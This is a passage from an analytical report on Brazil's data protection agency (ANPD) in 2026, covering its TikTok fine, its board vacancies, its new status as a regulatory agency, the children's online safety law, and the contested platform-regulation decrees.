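The unfinished rules include those on individuals' rights, data sharing by public bodies, biometric and health data, anonymisation, artificial intelligence and the minimum security standards that the LGPD has called for since 2018. The LGPD's duties apply even without these rules, but companies are less certain how to comply, and the ANPD has fewer specific rules to cite when it accuses them of a violation. The delay over public-sector data sharing is especially awkward because the federal government is connecting more of its databases.

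The ANPD also produced eight regulations and formal statements of interpretation, 13 guides, 20 calls for evidence and 18 public consultations. Guides are quicker to write and easier to revise than regulations, which suits the guidance-first approach, but they are also easier for companies to ignore.

### The TikTok fine

On 25 August 2026 the ANPD published a fine of 153.7 million reais against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The fine was more than 10,000 times the one it gave Telekall in 2023. The ANPD (2026) found five violations of the LGPD in how TikTok handled the data of children and adolescents. The maximum fine for five violations would be 250 million reais.

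Anyone could watch a TikTok feed without an account, and the ANPD found that ByteDance processed minors' data there without a valid legal basis and did too little to prevent it. The ANPD made the same two findings about the registration of minors who opened accounts. The fifth violation, which applied to use with and without an account, was that ByteDance had not shown that its protective measures worked.

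The ANPD ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected unlawfully. ByteDance also committed to a compliance plan. Accounts of users under 16 will start with the strictest privacy settings, which they can change only with permission from a parent or guardian. The feed available without an account will carry no advertising in Brazil, show only content suitable for all ages, and stop after 12 hours. Its users cannot post, comment, send messages or follow others.

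The ANPD based the fine on the LGPD, although Panho's report linked it to the Digital ECA, the 2025 law on children's safety online. The agency's inspectors had set out their findings in a 2024 technical note, before the Digital ECA existed. However, the board approved the compliance plan on condition that TikTok also meets the Digital ECA's requirements for checking users' ages.

The case is the best evidence that the ANPD could act against a large foreign company. But the agency took about two years to get from the technical note to a penalty, and the inspection department's decision could be appealed to the board. The six-year review does not make clear whether ByteDance has paid, and in October the ANPD was still checking whether the company had carried out its orders.

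### The 2026 succession

Ortunho's term ended in early November 2026. Iagê Zendron Miola, a director, had taken over as interim director-president by 12 November, when he signed an order (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*). He was still signing in that role on 27 November (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*).

At least two of the five seats lack a permanent director. The ANPD's *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* for the second half of 2025 lists only Ortunho, Miola, Wimmer and Lorena Giuberti Coutinho, so Sabbat's seat was already empty. The August 2026 edition lists the same four. Ortunho's departure opened another vacancy.

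It is less clear whether Wimmer is still a director. She was in August 2026, but if her second four-year term directly followed her first, it would have ended the same week as Ortunho's. That would leave only Miola and Coutinho, both appointed by Lula, one short of a majority of the board. If her second term began later, when she took office again, she could still be serving.

Law 9.986 provides substitutes for vacant seats. The board proposes senior members of the agency's staff, and the President selects three and ranks them. A substitute can fill a seat for up to 180 days in a row before the next one takes over. If the President makes no selection by 31 January of the following year, the longest-serving superintendent fills the vacancy. Substitutes allow a board to keep making decisions, but they have no fixed term to protect them, and they return to work under the directors who replace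 them. Miola, by contrast, already had his own seat when he took over the presidency.

Leaving a seat empty also shortens the next director's term, because under Law 9.986 a term starts when the previous one ends, whatever the date of the appointment. For example, a successor to Sabbat who took office in November 2026 would already have lost a year of the term.

In early December it was still unclear whom Lula would nominate. He won re-election in October, but the Senate that takes office in February 2027 will have a right-wing majority. The government therefore wanted to speed up its nominations to regulatory agencies, according to VEJA's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026). If Wimmer has left and Lula fills every vacancy, he will have chosen the entire board, though over several years and with the Senate's consent each time.

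Bill 2.896/2022, which is before the Senate, could widen his choice. It would relax the 36-month exclusion for people who have helped to run a party or an election campaign. The Chamber's version, passed in December 2022, cuts the exclusion to 30 days for both regulatory agencies and state-owned companies. The Senate rapporteur, Eliziane Gama, would abolish it for agencies and keep it unchanged for state-owned companies, while the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, suggested 90 days. Senators of both camps also objected to dropping the ban on officials' relatives. Because senators could not agree, the Senate postponed the vote on 2 December and again the next day, according to Senado Notícias' *Davi defende versão da Câmara da proposta sobre agências reguladoras* (2026).

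The bill would affect the ANPD without singling it out, because Law 15.352 ties the agency's future appointments to the statute the bill would amend. Someone who helped run a campaign in October 2026 cannot join the ANPD's board until October 2029 under the current rule, but would be eligible before then under the Chamber's version.

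## How did a data protection authority become a regulator of digital platforms?

The ANPD gained its new duties in two stages. In September 2025, it became a regulatory agency and took on enforcement of a law on children's online safety. In May 2026, President Lula issued a decree putting it in charge of overseeing how internet platforms handle illegal content. Because Congress did not pass a new law for this, the platform role has a weaker legal basis than the child-safety role.

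### The acts of 17 September 2025

Three connected acts have the same date. Law 15.211, the Digital ECA (Estatuto Digital da Criança e do Adolescente), covers digital products and services aimed at children and adolescents or likely to be used by them. *Lei nº 15.211* (2025) defines its enforcer only as an autonomous administrative authority, a public entity "created by law". Decree 12.622 gave that role to the ANPD, as Ortunho's timeline shows. This division fits the constitutional rule Temer cited in his 2018 veto, since Congress defined the task and the President chose the body.

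The third act, MP 1.317, turned the Authority into the Agency. Congress converted the measure into Law 15.352 on 25 February 2026. The same law set 17 March 2026 as the Digital ECA's effective date, which gave the ANPD six months to prepare.

Under the Digital ECA, the ANPD sets minimum standards for parental controls and age checks. It can demand impact reports from companies and decides how social networks should suspend accounts that seem to belong to underage users. It also sets the terms on which researchers and journalists can get data about a service's effects on children. Companies that break the rules face warnings and fines. Another decree created a national policy on children's rights online and authorised a national centre to sort reports of abuse.

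The ANPD has to reconcile age checks with the LGPD, which requires companies to collect as little data as they need. A platform that verifies ages usually has to collect more data about all its users. The government has barred the agency from adopting rules that lead to mass surveillance, but the ANPD still has to decide how much proof of age is enough.

### What agency status added

Law 15.352 made the ANPD the twelfth body on the list in Law 13.848, the general statute on regulatory agencies. It added functional, administrative and financial autonomy to the technical and decision-making autonomy that the LGPD already guaranteed. The law also lists a legal office and an audit office among the agency's bodies, and makes the ANPD, not the federal government, the defendant in lawsuits over its actions.

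The biggest practical change was that the ANPD gained its own career track, with 200 posts for data protection specialists. To avoid extra spending, the law abolished 797 vacant clerical posts and used the money for the specialists and 18 management positions. Specialists earn the same as their counterparts at the electricity, telecoms and aviation agencies, from about 17,700 reais a month at entry to 29,100 at the top. ANPD specialists can close premises, seize goods and call the police if someone obstructs an inspection.

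The ANPD also gained a seat on the council that manages the fund for collective rights, so it has a say in how the government spends the money from its fines.

When ANPD became an agency, it took on more accountability duties. The board must approve a strategic plan, a yearly management plan, and programmes for integrity and risk management. It must also publish a detailed annual report. The first, ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado* (2026), compares the agency's work in 2025 with its indicators, strategic objectives and regulatory agenda. The LGPD already required public consultation and impact analysis before new regulations.

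### The structure set in March 2026

Lula approved the agency's structure in March, in *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026). The decree took effect 21 days later, when the old Authority ceased to exist and the Agency assumed its full powers. The Board of Directors and the CNPD keep their roles. Below the board are an internal affairs office, an ombudsman, the legal and audit offices, and departments called superintendencies, which the board can organise in its internal rules. ANPD (2026) planned to write those rules in the first half of the year.

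Management and advisory positions rose from 52 to 118. Directors other than the president moved up two levels in the civil service, which partly addresses Laura Schertel's 2019 complaint that their rank was too low. The decree also gives new directors the five-year terms set by Law 9.986 instead of the four-year terms in the LGPD. Regulatory decisions need an absolute majority of the board's members, and the director-president can break a tie.

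The ombudsman handles complaints about the ANPD itself. The President chooses this official with the Senate's approval, for a single three-year term, and the board cannot dismiss them.

The decree makes the agency more independent in one respect, by dropping the vague 2020 exception that favoured the government's lawyers, the AGU. But the ANPD's legal office still follows the AGU's general guidance, and the head of the AGU nominates that office's chief.

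The Ministry of Justice gained influence. The minister formally proposes candidates for the board and opens disciplinary proceedings against directors. The ministry also chairs the CNPD and, after consulting the board, draws up the three-name lists for its non-government seats. The "double filter" that members of Congress criticised in 2020 therefore remains, with the ministry replacing the board.

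### From Article 19 to the ANPD

The ANPD's role in regulating platforms began with a Supreme Court ruling on Article 19 of the Marco Civil, the 2014 framework law for the internet. Article 19 generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the court ruled that this rule no longer protected fundamental rights sufficiently. According to Courthouse News' *Brazil gives data agency power to enforce Supreme Court's Big Tech ruling*, the court relied on "progressive unconstitutionality", under which a rule can be valid when Congress passes it and become inadequate as circumstances change.

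The ruling changed when platforms are liable but left important terms open, including "systemic failure". Congress had not passed any of the bills on platform regulation. On 20 May 2026, Lula signed two decrees to fill the gap. Decree 12.975, published in the Diário Oficial da União the next day, amends the 2016 rules that implement the Marco Civil. It sets out platforms' duties and puts the ANPD in charge of regulating those duties, inspecting platforms and investigating violations.

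| Content | When a platform is liable | What the ANPD examines |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes, including terrorism, incitement to suicide, discrimination, sexual crimes against children, and crimes against women | When it systemically fails to remove the content immediately | Whether its measures for prevention and removal are adequate |
| Other crimes, except those against honour | When it fails to remove the content after a notice, unless there is reasonable doubt that it is criminal | How diligently and quickly it handles notices overall |
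| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | When it disobeys a specific court order | The courts decide liability |
| Illegal content in paid promotion or artificial distribution networks | Liability presumed, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time | Whether it screens advertisements and keeps records of them for a year |

The ANPD judges platforms' systems, not individual posts. A platform fails systemically if it cannot prove that its measures offer the highest level of safety the technology allows and limit the mass circulation of the listed crimes. One illegal post is not enough to prove such a failure. The decree also bars the agency from penalising a platform solely for keeping or removing one reported item, or asking it to moderate a particular post. Private messages, email and closed video meetings are exempt from most of these duties.

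The decree leaves the ANPD much to decide, because it sets no number of posts, error rate or removal time that would count as systemic failure. Francisco Brito Cruz, a law professor, told Courthouse News that the agency's power to set such parameters was the decree's main innovation, and that courts, not the ANPD, should still determine civil liability.

The ANPD also enforces the companion decree, *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026), which protects women from violence online. Platforms must remove intimate content published without consent within two hours of a notice from the victim or her representative. They have six hours to remove manifestly illegal content or explain why they are keeping it, and 24 hours in other cases of violence against women. They must also reduce the reach of coordinated attacks without waiting for a complaint.

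The two decrees are not fully consistent. Decree 12.975 requires a court order for crimes against honour, but the six-hour deadline also covers slander, defamation and insult against women (Ramalho, 2026, *Moraes analisará decreto de Lula contestado por risco de censura*). It is also not entirely clear whether the ANPD could punish a platform for missing the two-hour deadline once, because the ban on penalties over single items refers only to the general notice rules in Decree 12.975.

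Both decrees took effect on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm BMA (2026), though Ramalho gives the date as 22 July. By 19 August the ANPD had its first case under the new framework, concerning the chat platform Discord. Pablo Ortellado, a professor of public policy at the University of São Paulo, called the decision important but said it was too early to assess the agency's new role (Dall'Agnol, 2026, *'Xerife das redes', ANPD estreia novo marco de regulação das plataformas*).

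### Can a decree give the ANPD this power?

Critics argue that only Congress could choose the regulator, define platforms' duties and set the procedure for penalties. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits Ramalho described also argue that the Supreme Court had left these matters to Congress, and that the decrees create obligations the court never ordered.

Samara Castro, chief of staff at the Presidency's communications secretariat, replied that the decrees create no new obligations and only bring existing rules into line with the court's interpretation (Coutinho, 2026, *STF deve dar sinalização final sobre Marco Civil*). The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) supported the government. It called the initiative legitimate, since the ruling had left a legal gap, and said the ANPD's new role was consistent with its duties under the Digital ECA (CGI.br, 2026, *Nota Pública sobre os Decretos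 nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026*).

The government's reply is more convincing on the duties than on the penalties. A President may issue decrees to carry out laws and organise the administration, so Lula could give an existing agency the job of enforcing existing law. Decree 12.975 bases the ANPD's power on the LGPD, the Digital ECA and the Marco Civil, especially Articles 10 to 12 of the Marco Civil. Those articles protect users' records, data and private communications and penalise violations, but they do not mention failure to remove terrorist propaganda or incitement to racism. The ANPD therefore has a firm basis for fines in cases about children or personal data, but a fine for systemic failure in other areas would be easier to challenge.

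In late July, at least two lawsuits challenged the decrees, one in a federal court and one in the Supreme Court, but neither had stopped them from taking effect. The rapporteur in the Supreme Court case is Alexandre de Moraes, whom Ramalho's report describes as the court's leading defender of platform oversight. The court had also revisited its Article 19 ruling. On 11 June it reached a majority for a 60-day implementation period and adjusted its position on liability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazilian Supreme Court ruling on the constitutionality of Article 19*.

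Even if the decrees survive in court, a later President could change or repeal them with another decree, as Cruz pointed out. The ANPD's role as a platform regulator is therefore less secure than its duties under the LGPD, which only a law could remove.

### The censorship objection

Senator Esperidião Amin argues that platforms will remove lawful posts in advance to avoid liability. His proposal, PDL 460/2026, would suspend Decree 12.975. Congress can use this type of measure to stop a presidential decree that exceeds the President's powers, and the President cannot veto it. Amin was still calling for a vote on it and similar proposals on 12 August (Senado Federal, *Para Amin, decreto sobre plataformas na internet estimula censura prévia*, 2026).

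The decree has several safeguards against excessive removal. A platform can keep a post up if there is reasonable doubt that the post is criminal, and it must consider context, religious freedom, satire and criticism. If it removes a post, it must tell the author why and how to contest the decision. The Steering Committee concluded that these procedures pose no risk to freedom of expression.

That conclusion is too strong, because users can contest a removal only after the post has disappeared, and many will not bother. But much of the incentive that worries Amin comes from the Supreme Court's ruling, which would still expose platforms to lawsuits if Congress suspended the decree. The ANPD could reduce the problem by examining wrongful removals as closely as failures to remove posts. Its rules allow this, since they require platforms to prevent abusive notices and handle complaints proportionately.

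### Impact on smaller companies

ABLE sued in July and asked the court to suspend both decrees because the government had issued them without an impact analysis. It argued that the rules could favour the largest companies and drive out small platforms (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*). Industry groups had made a similar point in May, when their *Carta Aberta* (2026) warned of excessive removals, higher compliance costs and uniform duties for very different businesses.

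Decree 12.975 allows the ANPD to set different requirements according to a company's size, its influence over what users see and the risk of its service. This answers part of the objection, but until the agency uses that power, a small forum and a global social network have many of the same duties. The agency must carry out an impact analysis before it issues its own regulations, so it will have to study the costs that ABLE says the government ignored. That duty does not apply to the President's decrees, which limits its value to ABLE in court. The suit was pending when the decrees took effect.

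### Competition from the Justice Ministry

Technology companies have also worried that the ANPD will have too little control over platform policy, a political dispute that no court has to settle. In September 2026, a new initiative by the Ministry of Justice strengthened their fear that several parts of the government would compete to write the rules (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*).

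The decrees give some grounds for the fear. They make the ANPD the regulator, but the justice minister decides how platforms report evidence of crimes to the authorities and sets up a working group on support for women. Consumer protection bodies can notify platforms of misleading advertisements, as can the AGU when the advertisements concern public policies. Companies may therefore receive demands from several public bodies about the same content.

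The overlap is more sensitive because the minister who proposes candidates for the ANPD's board also leads a ministry with its own plans for platforms. A clear written division of work would help, and the ANPD must already maintain a permanent forum with other regulators.

### Artificial intelligence

Decree 12.976 bans internet services from using AI to create or alter intimate content depicting another person, and requires AI services to block requests for such content. The ANPD will write the detailed rules, which must consider a service's traffic and risk.

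The version of Bill 2.338/2023 that the Senate passed in December 2024 would expand the ANPD's role much further by making it the coordinator of a national system of AI regulation. Within that system, existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors. The ANPD would need expertise in fields far from data protection and the authority to coordinate older and larger agencies.

### Staff and the new career

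The ANPD grew from 50 staff in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, including requisitioned civil servants and temporary workers. Its first competitive entry examination offers 50 of the 200 specialist posts in Law 15.352. Successful candidates must also pass a training course before joining. The law does not guarantee that the agency will fill the remaining 150 posts, because each appointment needs room in the federal budget.

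Requisitioned staff will remain important in the meantime. Other federal bodies generally cannot refuse the ANPD's requests for civil or military personnel, and Law 15.352 lets the agency make such requests until 31 December 2028. Beatriz Kira had expected this power to end two years earlier. The deadline should not cause many staff to leave at once, because individual requisitions have no fixed end date and staff already at the ANPD when the law took effect can stay without new permission from their home institutions. From 2029, however, the agency will have to recruit most new specialists through examinations.

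The government set the ANPD's structure and its 118 management and advisory positions in March 2026, when the agency's duties covered the LGPD and the Digital ECA. The platform decrees followed two months later and created no further posts, which adds to the pressure on the agency.
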